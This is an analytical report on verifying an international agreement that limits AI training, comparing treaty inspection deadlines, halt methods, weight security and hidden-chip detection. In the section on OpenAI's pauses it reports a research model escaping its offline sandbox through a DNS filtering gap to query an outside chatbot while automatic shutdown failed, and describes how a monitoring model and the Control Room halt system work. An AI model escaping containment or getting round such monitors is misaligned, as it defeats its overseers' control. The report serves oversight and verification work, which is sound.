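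Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, the accused state gets at least 12 hours' notice before inspectors arrive in the country. From the time they arrive, the state has 12 hours to start recording vehicles that leave the site, 36 hours to bring the inspectors to the site's boundary and 108 hours to let them in. The inspectors can stay for 84 hours unless the state agrees to more.

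Inspections start sooner at sites that the state has already declared. A table in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2006), a US Commerce Department bulletin, shows that the inspection of a declared site must begin within 27 hours of the inspectors' arrival, or 39 hours if the host proposes a different boundary. At an undeclared site, the two sides can spend up to 72 hours there arguing about the boundary.

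The *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* gives states less time to explain themselves but makes inspections harder to approve. A state has 48 hours to answer another state's question, or 72 hours if that state has requested an inspection. The Executive Council must decide within 96 hours of the request, and approval requires at least 30 members' votes. Inspectors arrive within six days of the request. They can work for 60 days, with a possible extension of 70 more, because finding traces of an underground explosion may require drilling.

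IAEA inspectors can get in sooner under the Additional Protocol, the 1997 template that widened their access. It gives them "complementary access" to check for undeclared nuclear material or resolve an inconsistency in a state's declarations, normally with at least 24 hours' notice. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *IAEA Additional Protocol* (2021), two hours' notice is enough for other places on a nuclear site if inspectors request access in conjunction with certain inspections there. The Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements* adds that the notice can be even shorter in exceptional circumstances.

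| | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | IAEA complementary access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to explain | 10 days | 48 or 72 hours | The state must have a chance to respond |
| Approval | Automatic unless three-quarters of the council object | At least 30 votes in favour | No vote by other states |
| Speed | 12 hours' notice, then access within 27 to 108 hours of arrival | Arrival within 6 days of the request | Usually 24 hours' notice, sometimes 2 |
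| Use | None anywhere by May 2006 | Unavailable until the treaty enters into force | Regular |

The Chemical Weapons Convention makes a challenge inspection easy to start on paper, but nobody started one in its first nine years, although governments accused one another of violations. Baker found that the IAEA investigates suspect sites much more often under Additional Protocols than under its older agreements, because the political barrier is lower. A request from an agency that regularly visits nuclear sites is much less accusatory than a demand from a rival government. By March 2023, 141 states had an Additional Protocol in force, according to the IAEA's *Broader Information Broader Access Broader Conclusion*.

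### Managed access

Inspectors rarely see everything. Under managed access, the host can hide sensitive things unrelated to the suspicion, but must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in some other way. For example, it might lift part of a cover or let an inspector look into a room from the doorway. The Chemical Weapons Convention forbids hosts from using these protections to conceal a violation. IAEA inspectors must also arrange managed access when a state asks for it, according to *Additional Protocol (AP) Basics* (2021), a summary by NNSA, the US nuclear security agency.

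Some of the Convention's methods would work well in a data centre:

- Inspectors can choose a sample of buildings or rooms at random. In a data centre they could choose racks, and the sampling arithmetic for training records would apply to them too.
- The host can limit chemical analysis to whether a sample contains a listed substance. The isolated audit room in Cankaya's design works in a similar way, since only a verdict leaves it.
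- The host can cover equipment. Covers could hide the design of a cooling system while inspectors counted chips and traced cables.

Other rules in the Convention would be harmful in an AI agreement. The Convention lets hosts log off computers and switch off devices that display data. This protects a chemical company's secrets without hiding the chemicals, but in a data centre it could erase the evidence. An AI agreement would have to require the operator to leave suspect machines running, or to commit to the contents of their memory before anyone touched the machines.

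The Convention's rules on leaving the site are also too loose. Inspectors can check departing vehicles under managed access, but people and their private cars are exempt. That exemption is reasonable when the concern is a tank of nerve agent, but it would let someone carry out several terabytes of weights on a drive in their pocket.

### Three inspections or seven

States sometimes limit how many inspections they will accept each year, which limits how many suspicions inspectors can follow up. In 1963, for example, there was a dispute over whether a nuclear test ban should allow three or seven inspections a year. Daley explains that seismologists couldn't always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some events would need a visit, but visits would also give foreign inspectors a chance to spy.

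Suppose the instruments left 50 unexplained events a year, one of them a secret test, and inspectors chose which ones to visit at random. Three visits would give a 6 per cent chance of investigating the test, and seven would give 14 per cent. Better seismology could reduce the number of unexplained events, but a government would still have to decide whether 6 per cent was enough, or whether 14 per cent was worth the extra risk of spying.

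The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and they eventually left underground tests out of the treaty. Daley expects similar arguments over AI, with opponents of an agreement citing every imaginable way to cheat as proof that nobody can verify it.

An inspection quota for data centres would achieve little without effective screening. Twenty inspections a year would cover about 2 per cent of the 876 false alarms in the earlier example. If an independent test first reduced these to nine a year, the same quota would cover all of them and leave 11 inspections for suspicions from other sources.

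### What MIRI's draft treaty provides

The inspection rules in Scher and colleagues' draft agreement are based on the Chemical Weapons Convention but set shorter deadlines. When one state notifies another of a concern, the second state must acknowledge the notice within 36 hours and provide an explanation within five days. The Convention allows ten days for the explanation. Scher and colleagues halved that because digital developments spread quickly, and they think even five days may be too long.

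If the explanation is inadequate, the concerned state can take the matter to the agreement's Executive Council, which can collect more documents, hold closed technical meetings or approve a challenge inspection. If the council approves an inspection, the host must give access within 24 hours. While the host prepares, officials from another state may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, which would address the risk of someone carrying out a drive in a pocket. Both the accuser and the accused must approve the inspectors. Each country would face at most 20 challenge inspections a year, though the council could change this limit.

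The draft's weakness is that the United States or China, if suspected of a violation, could block both the inspection and a ruling against it. The two countries are the council's only initial members, and both decisions would require consensus. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an accused state has no vote on whether to stop the inspection.

Scher and colleagues partly make up for this elsewhere in the draft. The technical body they propose would pass everything it learned to both governments, unfiltered, and each government would also run its own verification effort. Each could reach its own conclusion and act on it, as the parties to bilateral arms control treaties have generally done. But if the two governments disagreed, other countries would have to decide which one to believe.

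### A procedure with short deadlines

An agreement to detect prohibited training could combine the most useful parts of these treaties. In this illustration, the deadlines run from the original alarm, and the case moves to the next step whenever a deadline passes without a response, so that the operator gains nothing by delaying.

| Step | Who decides | Deadline | If the operator is silent or refuses |
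|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic retest on different hardware | Software that both sides have approved | 2 hours | Counts as another failed test |
| Opening more committed records | Verifier, choosing at random | 8 hours | Each missing record is a failure, and the site visit can begin at once |
| Written explanation | Technical staff of a joint body | 20 hours | The case goes on without one |
| Remote questions to the engineers | The same staff | 30 hours | The joint body requests access |
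| Access to the site | Head of the joint body, unless a large majority of a council objects | Inspectors inside by 54 hours and finished by 78 | A breach in itself, whatever caused the alarm |
| Ruling | A panel appointed in advance | 96 hours | The panel rules on the evidence it has |

Most cases should end at one of the first two steps, before they reach diplomats. The written explanation should identify a cause that the parties recognised in their trials and give evidence for it. An honest operator may not know the cause within 20 hours, since a subtle software error can take much longer to find. The operator should be able to say so without penalty if it opens more records and lets inspectors watch the machines in the meantime.

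Refusing access must have its own consequences, because otherwise every violator would refuse. But refusal shouldn't count as proof of a prohibited run, since a state might be protecting a military secret in the same building. Treating obstruction as a separate breach lets the other side respond without claiming to know what the chips were doing.

The panel could rule that the alarm had an innocent cause, that the operator broke a reporting rule, or that the operator carried out prohibited training. It also needs a fourth option, because the evidence in some cases will still be unclear after four days. Cankaya wants every investigation to end in a verdict of error or malice, but the panel could call these cases unresolved and order closer monitoring.

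Most treaties leave the final judgement to governments. Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention report facts and describe how well the host cooperated, and the Executive Council decides whether a violation occurred. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the test ban. A panel of independent experts would be faster, but a powerful state might not accept its ruling.

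### The 29-day run at different speeds

Take the run of 10²⁷ FLOP on a million chips, which lasts 29 days and produces a usable checkpoint on day 23. Suppose that daily audits raise an alarm on day 3, that the data centre is a declared site and that inspectors need a day to travel each way. For MIRI's draft, suppose also that the council takes two days to approve an inspection and that the inspection lasts 84 hours. At the maximum times allowed, the cases would develop like this:

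| | Chemical weapons rules, clarification first | Chemical weapons rules, immediate inspection | MIRI's draft | Illustrative procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation due | Day 15 | None requested | Day 8 | Day 4 |
| Inspectors get access | Day 17 | Day 5 | Day 11 | Day 5 |
| Inspection ends | Day 21 | Day 9 | Day 15 | Day 6 |
| Preliminary report | Day 25 | Day 13 | No deadline | Not needed |
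| Final report or ruling | Report by day 51 | Report by day 39 | No deadline | Ruling by day 7 |

Under the chemical weapons rules, asking for clarification first would use up most of the available time, and the preliminary inspection report would arrive two days after the checkpoint. An immediate inspection would produce that report ten days before the checkpoint, but the final report would still come after the run had ended. The treaty sets no deadline for the council's ruling. Under the test ban's rules, inspectors would arrive by day 9, but their first progress report might not be due until day 32.

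MIRI's draft could be fast enough if the council wanted it to be. The illustrative procedure would leave 16 days to stop the run. It would still be too slow for the run of 10²⁶ FLOP on the same chips, which produces a usable checkpoint on day 2, before the alarm. For runs that short, the parties would have to let the monitoring system restrict the chips before anyone investigates.

Much of the time saved comes from work that the parties can do before anyone is under suspicion. The Chemical Weapons Convention already shows this, since its deadline for starting an inspection is 81 hours earlier at a declared site than at one whose boundary is in dispute. An AI agreement could settle in advance:

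- the boundary of each site, and which areas inspectors may enter;
- a list of approved inspectors with visas, some of them stationed near the largest data centres;
- how the operator will cover sensitive equipment;
- the retest software, and the rule for choosing further records at random;
- the panel's members, and a rota that keeps enough of them available.

National law can also cause delays. When another country asks about an American chemical plant, the Bureau of Industry and Security gives the company five working days to answer in writing, which is longer than the whole illustrative procedure. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, the US government has to seek a criminal warrant. Legislators could make consent to inspection a condition of operating a large cluster, though companies might challenge such a law in court.

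The final ruling would be much harder to prepare in advance. Software can show that a record is missing or that a rerun failed, but people have to decide whether the operator's explanation is believable and whether the evidence is strong enough to accuse a powerful state.

### Harassment and mistaken accusations

Fast procedures can hurt innocent operators. A government could demand inspections to disrupt a rival's data centres or learn about them. MIRI's limit of 20 inspections a year applies to a country, so it would allow all 20 at the same site. If each lasted 84 hours, inspectors would be there for 70 days of the year. Short deadlines also give an operator less time to find a fault, and make a panel more likely to mistake a bug for a violation.

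Existing treaties have penalties meant to discourage states from abusing inspection requests. After a challenge inspection, the council under the Chemical Weapons Convention considers whether the state that requested it misused its right to do so and, if so, whether that state should pay some of the cost. The test ban treaty is stricter. Its council could suspend an abusive state's right to request inspections or to sit on the council, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organisation that would carry out the treaty.

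These penalties may also discourage justified requests, because an accuser can't know beforehand what inspectors will find. The early history of the Chemical Weapons Convention suggests that states are more likely to underuse challenge inspections than to overuse them. An AI agreement should therefore penalize only requests made in bad faith, not reasonable ones that turn out to be wrong.

If inspectors visited every large site at random times each month, a visit would seem less like an accusation, and they could investigate an alarm during what looked like a routine visit. Keeping the early steps confidential would also help, because a government that has publicly accused a rival will find it hard to admit that a faulty network card caused the alarm.

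Mistakes are also more likely if officials start by assuming the worst. Panda and McKeon warn against worst-case thinking in verification, although they recognise that governments struggle to avoid it when a technology could have very serious consequences. Giving the panel the normal fault rates from the trials before it saw the evidence would help it judge how unusual an alarm was.

An operator could exploit a quota meant to prevent harassment by causing a series of harmless anomalies early in the year, letting inspectors use up their 20 visits on them, and then starting a prohibited run. To prevent this, the parties could exempt visits that follow a failed retest or a missing record, and count only those based on one government's own suspicions.

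## Stopping the run and securing the weights

A ruling on day 7 of the 29-day run leaves 16 days before the first usable checkpoint. In that time, somebody has to halt the computation, keep the checkpoints from leaving the site and decide what happens to the partly trained model. Halting the computation and securing the checkpoints are both necessary, because the violator can finish the run elsewhere with a copied checkpoint, and the model will keep improving in the violator's own building if the chips keep running.

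### Halting the computation

| Method | Who could do it | How the verifier would know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the job in software | The operator, in seconds or minutes | The chips' current falls to its idle pattern and traffic between them stops | The operator can restart the job just as quickly |
| Unplugging the cables between groups of chips | The operator's staff, in hours or days, with inspectors watching | Seals on the empty sockets | Training that fits inside one group can continue |
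| Cutting the power | The host government or the electricity company | Meters on the supply and on the backup generators | Every other user of the site loses service |
| Letting a permit expire | A joint body, if the chips needed its permission to run | The chips stop | The hardware doesn't exist yet |

Unplugging cables is probably the best method at a site that also serves customers, because separate groups of chips can go on answering questions. Cutting the power is quicker, but it erases the chips' working memory, which may hold good evidence of what they were doing. It also does little harm to the model, since an operator that saves a checkpoint every hour loses at most an hour of training.

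Foreign inspectors can't end a job, pull out cables or cut the power if the host government objects. Chips that needed a permit to run, however, would stop unless the permit was renewed. If permits lasted a day, a state that expelled the inspectors would lose the use of its chips within 24 hours. This requires hardware that the owner can't bypass, such as flexHEGs. Each government would worry that its rival might withhold permits to damage its economy, so permits could renew automatically as long as the taps and sensors kept reporting and the panel hadn't ordered a halt.

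### Keeping the checkpoints inside

An operator knows it is under suspicion as soon as the verifier asks for extra records. It could then copy a two-terabyte checkpoint over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection in 27 minutes, long before anyone reached the site. Limits on outgoing data must therefore be in place before the alarm, and the verifier should be able to tighten them when a retest fails.

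A limit of 10 megabits per second would let out 432 gigabytes during a four-day inquiry. That is about a fifth of the model at 16 bits per weight, but 86 per cent of a version rounded to four bits. A limit of one megabit per second would let out only 43 gigabytes. A cluster used only for training could probably operate under that limit for four days, but a site with millions of customers could not.

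The operator's guards or the host's police would have to control the doors, with inspectors beside them. They would check every drive against an inventory of serial numbers and search people as they left, as MIRI's draft would allow.

The verifier also has to know whether a copy of the weights left the site before the alarm, so its records must start before the first usable checkpoint. At some sites, counting outgoing bytes would be enough. If a training cluster has sent out 50 gigabytes since the run began, it can't have sent a model that takes up 500 gigabytes even at four bits per weight. The count is much less useful at sites that serve a model to the public, because a large site's ordinary daily traffic could equal the size of dozens of copies of the weights.

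### Sealing, deleting or finishing the model

Sealing suits the period before a ruling, because the parties can undo it if the alarm was false. The operator would encrypt the checkpoints with a key split between the two governments, so that neither could open the files alone. Before encryption, inspectors would compare the files with the operator's earlier commitments to confirm they were the right ones. The violator could still seize the drives, but would get only encrypted files. The remaining danger is that it kept an unencrypted copy elsewhere.

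Deletion has the same problem. Inspectors can watch a drive being shredded without knowing whether another drive holds a copy. The memory wipes proposed for Plan A test one machine of known capacity, so they can't show what is stored on a machine the verifier hasn't found or in memory missing from the specification.

Even a known machine is hard to wipe completely. The space that Amodo's trial wipe apparently missed could hold 50 copies of a two-terabyte model, or 200 copies at four bits per weight. After a serious violation, the parties could avoid this problem by destroying the drives, which are cheap compared with AI chips, and wiping only the chips' working memory.

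A verifier could come closest to proving deletion by combining a wipe with complete records of what left the site. If nothing large enough to be the model has left since the first usable checkpoint, and inspectors have wiped or destroyed everything on site that could store it, no copy should remain. A verifier that arrives after the run has ended lacks those records and can't reconstruct them. Even a verifier that was there from the start could miss a copy if one person carried out a drive without being searched.

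Whether the operator may finish the model depends on the rule it broke. Under Daley's agreement, an undeclared run is a breach because the other side didn't know about it, so the operator could remedy the breach by declaring the run and opening it to monitoring. It would keep the training it had already done, unless the panel made it start again from random weights. In the 29-day example, restarting would mean losing seven days of work. Under a size limit or a complete pause, continuing under supervision would let the operator finish the prohibited model, so the choice is between sealing the weights and deleting them.

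### How OpenAI halts its own runs

Companies have begun to build halt systems for a different reason, to stop models that misbehave during training. OpenAI paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August 2026. This was the first time it had paused any development in response to safety concerns, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI had rated an unreleased model, Astra, a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, and its policy called for a pause at that level.

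A second pause followed in September. A research model was practising a search task with an offline copy of the web. It reached the public internet through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network addresses, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It then queried an outside chatbot about the question it was working on. *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had not been enough.

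TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. OpenAI later extended the halt to all training and evaluation of its most capable models, and to any use of them with software tools. It decided not to resume training the model involved and planned a new run instead.

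The pause ended on 1 October, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November. OpenAI's frontier training now runs without live internet access, and its strongest models continually test the containment for weaknesses. During the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. An agreement could require similar documentation before a run restarts after an alarm, with the joint body reading it instead of the company's staff.

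In November, OpenAI also described a central system for stopping research jobs, in OpenAI's *Control Room*. 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a report from the Chinese news site Phoenix, explains how it works:

1. A monitoring model examines the reasoning and actions of the model in training. Depending on the risk, it alerts staff or pauses the job directly.
2. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's identification number to Control Room.
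3. The next time the job asks a model to generate something, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses if it doesn't.
4. Because the software stores permissions for a short time, a job can continue for up to 35 seconds after the order. OpenAI is working to make the stop immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again. Control Room covers all of OpenAI's research on frontier models, and the company is extending it to other research.

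OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, October 2026). In an outside test, METR found gaps in the coverage of OpenAI's internal monitoring.

These delays are short compared with a large training run. At 40 per cent utilisation, a million of the example's chips perform 1.4 × 10²² FLOP in 35 seconds and 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in two and a half hours. The larger figure is less than half a per cent of a 10²⁷ FLOP run, but more than three times the largest run that MIRI's draft would permit. An agreement with very low thresholds would therefore need halts as fast as Control Room's.

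Control Room blocks models from generating text or actions. Reinforcement learning can't continue without generation, but pretraining doesn't need it, so a verifier would have to stop a prohibited pretraining run in another way. The system also leaves the weights where they are. Its most useful feature for an agreement is that the work stops if the switch fails, which removes a violator's reason to sabotage it. In September, the automatic shutdown failed even for a company that wanted it to work, which is a reason to rehearse halts regularly.

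### Outside evaluators inside the companies

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff from METR, an outside evaluator, access like that of its own employees. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

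OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November. It describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce, four organisations that study AI systems. Each agrees the scope of its work with OpenAI. The rules provide for a secure room on site, conversations with employees, a way to settle disputes and cooling-off periods to limit conflicts of interest. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

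Evaluators with this access could make a company's claim to have halted a run much more believable. They could ask engineers whether the run had stopped, check the job records, and report if it had quietly resumed. But they only assess and report, and the company still decides whether to halt.

### Why a rival state is harder to stop

When OpenAI stopped its September run, it owned the chips, employed the staff and wanted the run to end. It had no reason to smuggle out a checkpoint, and it didn't have to prove to a competitor that it hadn't. If a rival caught a state running prohibited training, that state would want to keep the model and would have a reason to smuggle out a checkpoint. Its officials would also control the building where inspectors were trying to secure the model.

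OpenAI also set its own conditions for ending the pause and resumed work in less than two weeks. A state that halts at a rival's demand, by contrast, may have to wait until the rival is satisfied, while fearing that the rival is using the time to move ahead. Both sides might have to pause similar work during an inquiry, though either could then slow the other down by raising suspicions.

Company pauses also depend on policies that companies can change. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI was already rewriting the policy behind its August pause when it announced the pause, and Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause. The companies could reasonably decide these matters for themselves, but under a treaty, someone other than the accused party would have to decide whether a halt was necessary.

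### Consequences in stages

An agreement needs penalties that governments would actually impose, because, as Iklé argued, a violator has to expect the consequences to outweigh the gain. If the only penalty is to end the agreement, governments will be tempted to ignore anything short of a disaster. A series of measures agreed beforehand lets them respond to smaller breaches.

The table shows how some of these measures would perform against two runs on a million chips, using rough guesses about speed. One is the 29-day example, and the other is the 10²⁶ FLOP run, which takes about three days and produces a usable checkpoint on day 2.

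| Measure | Time to take effect | Can it stop the 29-day run? | Can it stop the three-day run? | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More inspections and more frequent audits | Days | Only if they lead to a halt | No | Low |
| Provisional halt before a ruling | Minutes to hours | Yes | Yes, if fast sensors trigger it | Moderate, mostly from false alarms |
| Loss of market access | Weeks | Only if the violator gives in to the threat | No | Low to moderate |
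| Loss of chip supplies | Months | No | No | Moderate |
| Financial sanctions and visa bans | Months | No | No | Moderate |
| Sabotage or attack on the data centre | Hours to weeks, depending on preparation | Yes | Only if everything was ready beforehand | Very high |

Provisional halts are the only measure here that could plausibly stop both runs without force, but they are also the most likely to hurt an innocent operator. In the earlier example of 1,000 groups of servers, the original test raised 876 false alarms a year. If each one stopped a single group for a two-hour retest, the site would lose only 0.02 per cent of its capacity.

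False alarms cause much longer delays if all 1,000 groups are working on one permitted training run, because stopping one group can hold up the rest. The same false alarms could then delay the run by up to 73 days a year. The parties could avoid most of this delay by halting a run only when five or more groups raise alarms in the same hour, which would very rarely happen by chance. A faulty software update could still trigger a halt, so an operator cleared by the inquiry should receive compensation, or at least extra time on its declared schedule.

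Since August, the EU has been able to order a model withdrawn from its market (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*). Losing European customers would be a serious penalty for a company that sells its models, but it would matter much less to a military laboratory that never intended to sell one. Such an order also leaves the weights with the developer.

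Cutting off chip sales slows the growth of a violator's computing power but doesn't affect the chips it already has. If a country's computing power would otherwise double every six months, a six-month embargo leaves it with half of what it would have had. The threat is strongest against countries that import all their advanced chips. China would find it hard to use this threat against the United States, because American companies design most of those chips. The United States has less left to withhold from China, because it already restricts sales there.

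Scher and colleagues combine several of these measures in MIRI's draft agreement. They propose export controls on AI chips and on the equipment and materials for making them, sanctions, visa bans and, "if needed", disrupting the development of superintelligence. They expect that a coalition led by the United States and China could suppress dangerous projects in other countries. They think it would have to, because an agreement between the two without global enforcement might last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

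This plan is much more convincing against a smaller country than against China or the United States, the coalition's two leaders. A smaller country has little hope of outlasting threats from both. If one of the leaders is the violator, the coalition would be acting against half of its own leadership, and a strike on the violator's data centres would be an attack on a nuclear power. A government would have to be very sure of its evidence before taking that risk, and the inquiry might have lasted only four days.

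*Plan A* accepts a version of this danger and tries to make it stable. Under the plan, governments intentionally enter a regime of "mutually assured compute destruction", a term adapted from nuclear deterrence. Presumably, each side could destroy the other's AI chips if the deal broke down, so neither would gain by breaking it. The plan also makes AI research fully transparent, which should leave fewer ambiguous alarms to fight over.

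Unlike most of the other measures, the threat to destroy chips still matters after the weights have been copied, because a violator with a hidden file but no large data centres can't run the model at scale. But a government that fears losing its chips has a reason to hide some or strike first, and an attack on computing power would also destroy services that hospitals and banks rely on. The threat might deter a deliberate violation, but carrying it out over a disputed rerun would be reckless.

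### When a copy already exists

If the weights have left the site, investigators should establish which checkpoint got out and then test the version that remains. The results would tell other governments what the model can do, so they could focus on the right defences. This is a good reason not to delete the violator's copy immediately. Investigators would need to run the test in a sealed facility, because it could otherwise spread the model further.

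Controlling chips can limit how widely the violator uses the copy, but can't prevent all use of it. A model with a trillion weights, each rounded to four bits, takes up about 500 gigabytes. An ordinary server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, so it could hold the model. MIRI's draft requires states to register only clusters larger than 16 H100s, so a single server of this kind would not have to be registered. If such a server could support 50 AI agents at once, 100,000 agents would need 16,000 chips. A verifier has a reasonable chance of finding an operation of that size.

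The verifier can also try to stop the copy from being improved. A checkpoint copied before the run ended still needs its final training, and adding new abilities takes further runs. Both require chips, so continued monitoring has some value even after the weights have been copied. A stolen model normally falls behind as other developers release stronger ones, but during a pause nobody else's models improve, so the copy could keep its advantage for years.

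That is a strong argument for changing the agreement instead of letting it collapse. The amended agreement could let the injured state train one model of the same size, under monitoring, while the other limits stayed in force. This would remove much of the violator's advantage without restarting an open race. But it would be a poor remedy if the agreement exists because nobody knows how to control such models. In that case, the two sides might do better to jointly seal the known copies, restrict large-scale inference and offer the violator relief from sanctions for handing over the rest, accepting that it might still keep a copy.

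Both governments would still have an interest in stopping the copy from spreading. If a criminal group stole the model from the violator, or one of the violator's employees sold it, the violator would be threatened too. The two sides could share what they know about where the file has been and tighten security everywhere it is stored, even while they argue over who should pay for the breach.

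## What monitoring misses and what it reveals

A state could keep perfect records at every data centre it has declared and do the prohibited run elsewhere. Attestation, network taps and power sensors produce evidence only about the chips they are attached to. Baker and colleagues therefore treat hidden data centres as a separate problem.

Monitoring declared sites can reveal too much. A rival may be able to use the data that show compliance to learn how many chips a state can use at short notice, or when its next model is due. A government that fears what inspectors will learn has a reason to declare fewer sites, which makes the problem of hidden chips worse.

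### How complete a count of chips must be

Suppose the world has 100 million AI chips like those in the earlier examples, and each needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling.

| Hidden chips | Share of the world's chips | Power needed | Time to complete 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 14 megawatts | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 0.1% | 140 megawatts | 29 days |
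| 500,000 | 0.5% | 700 megawatts | 6 days |
| 1 million | 1% | 1.4 gigawatts | 3 days |

To rule out a hidden site of 10,000 chips, a verifier would have to account for more than 99.99 per cent of the world's chips. If the world had only 10 million chips, 99.9 per cent would be enough. *Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, a forum post by a member of the team behind the Plan A scenario, notes that the required share rises as companies build more chips.

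A site with a million chips would be very hard to hide because it would use more electricity than a typical nuclear reactor produces. A site with 10,000 chips would use about as much as 12,000 American homes, which is not unusual for a large factory.

The chips need not all be in one place. Harack and colleagues make the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train large models across several distant data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a verifier must look for small sites as well as large ones.

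### Keeping track of chips

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips and their supply chain instead of relying on finding secret data centres. Few factories can make advanced chips, and a register of chips is still useful if a developer spreads a run over many buildings. The verifier would establish where the chips are on a starting date, through owners' reports and inspections or by watching the factories, and then keep them under observation.

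If governments let them in, inspectors could immediately start counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras to check that none leave. The alternative is to build a location check into the chip or into a second processor beside it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip sends back a signed reply. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the message left, the chip can be at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Repeating the check from servers in other places narrows down the chip's location.

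A location check needs no foreign visitors and can reveal only a chip's general whereabouts, which is an advantage for a state with secrets nearby. But anyone who extracted the chip's private key could answer the check from somewhere else. Chips also break, so a chip that stops answering isn't necessarily missing. Inspectors would need to see broken chips before removing them from the register.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines some of these checks that could be in place in about a year. They would check whether exported chips are where they should be, whether the buyers and renters are legitimate, and whether anyone is using the chips for a prohibited purpose. The US Bureau of Industry and Security, exporters or accredited auditors could carry them out.

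Avellar and Grunewald designed the checks for American export controls but think the checks could also help monitor international agreements. An agreement with China would have to cover chips from Chinese suppliers too, and American exporters have no sales records for those.

### Signs of a hidden data centre

A register can't be used to find chips that left the supply chain before anyone started counting. A verifier can find those chips only by looking for the building that houses them or hearing from someone who knows about it.

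Satellites can photograph construction work, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity records can show unexplained demand. According to Harack and colleagues, such evidence shows another state's activities in broad outline, including its investments in computing and power, but not what its computers are doing. Baker and colleagues likewise treat satellite images and public information as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification.

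People who work on a secret project know much more. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues agree that these need little preparation and no new technology, but call their effectiveness unclear. How well a whistleblower programme works depends on how many people are involved in the project and how loyal they are, and how well interviews work depends on how well those people can lie. Better lie detectors might help, though governments could also abuse them.

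The UN Scientific Advisory Board says protected employees could credibly confirm their employers' claims as well as expose false ones. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists whistleblowers among 28 possible ways to check compliance with limits on AI research, along with search warrants, reviews of training code and ordinary intelligence work. Some of these methods are not ready to use. A search warrant depends on the government wanting to find a violation, so it would work much better against a company than against the state that issues it.

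Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, recruit sources and break into computers without the suspect's permission. But a government that learns of a secret site this way may be unable to convince anyone else without exposing its source. Baker and colleagues note that intelligence gathering is more adversarial than the other methods and that its findings are harder for third parties to verify.

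### How long detection might take

*Plan A* estimates that the two governments would be able to trace 98.5 per cent of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A*, a July 2026 post on the blog Astral Codex Ten whose author wrote some of the scenario. Most chips are in enormous data centres, and manufacturers' customer records should lead to most of the others.

*Five Counterintuitive Insights from Plan A*, by the same team, estimates that a competent secret project in China could divert about half a per cent of the world's computing power, and that an American project could probably divert a similar amount. It puts the risk that a secret project overtakes the official ones, or gets far enough to force them to respond, at around 20 per cent. These figures are forecasters' judgements about a hypothetical agreement.

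The team also calculates that a country secretly using the untraced 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, as Astral Codex Ten explains. If that were the only danger, the other side could keep looking for that long. A rule against undeclared runs of 10²⁶ FLOP leaves far less time, because a violator with half a per cent of the world's chips could break it in six days, as the table above shows.

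The time until somebody finds the site depends on things that are hard to measure, but a simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose each person who knows about a secret run has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of reporting it, independently of the others. If *n* people know, the chance of at least one report within *t* years is

1 − 0.999^(*nt*).

| People who know | Even chance of a report after | Chance during a 289-day run | Chance over three years |
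|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7 years | 8% | 26% |
| 500 | 17 months | 33% | 78% |
| 2,000 | 4 months | 79% | 99.8% |

The three-year column applies if the violator must first obtain the chips and spend about two years building the site. The window for detecting a hidden site can therefore open long before training starts. The verifier loses that extra time if the building and chips are already in place when the agreement begins.

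Workers on a hidden project don't decide independently whether to report it, and a government would choose workers it trusted. A tip would only start an inquiry, so searches for hidden chips can take months or years, while monitoring at a declared site can raise an alarm within a day. Such searches are most likely to give warning of large, slow projects.

### Why access that reassures also exposes

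Most arms races never produce an agreement to limit them. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that this is because a state will accept limits only if it can see enough of its rival's activities to be confident that the rival is complying. But the same access can also expose weaknesses that an enemy could exploit in a later crisis or war. Daley takes this explanation as his first warning for AI.

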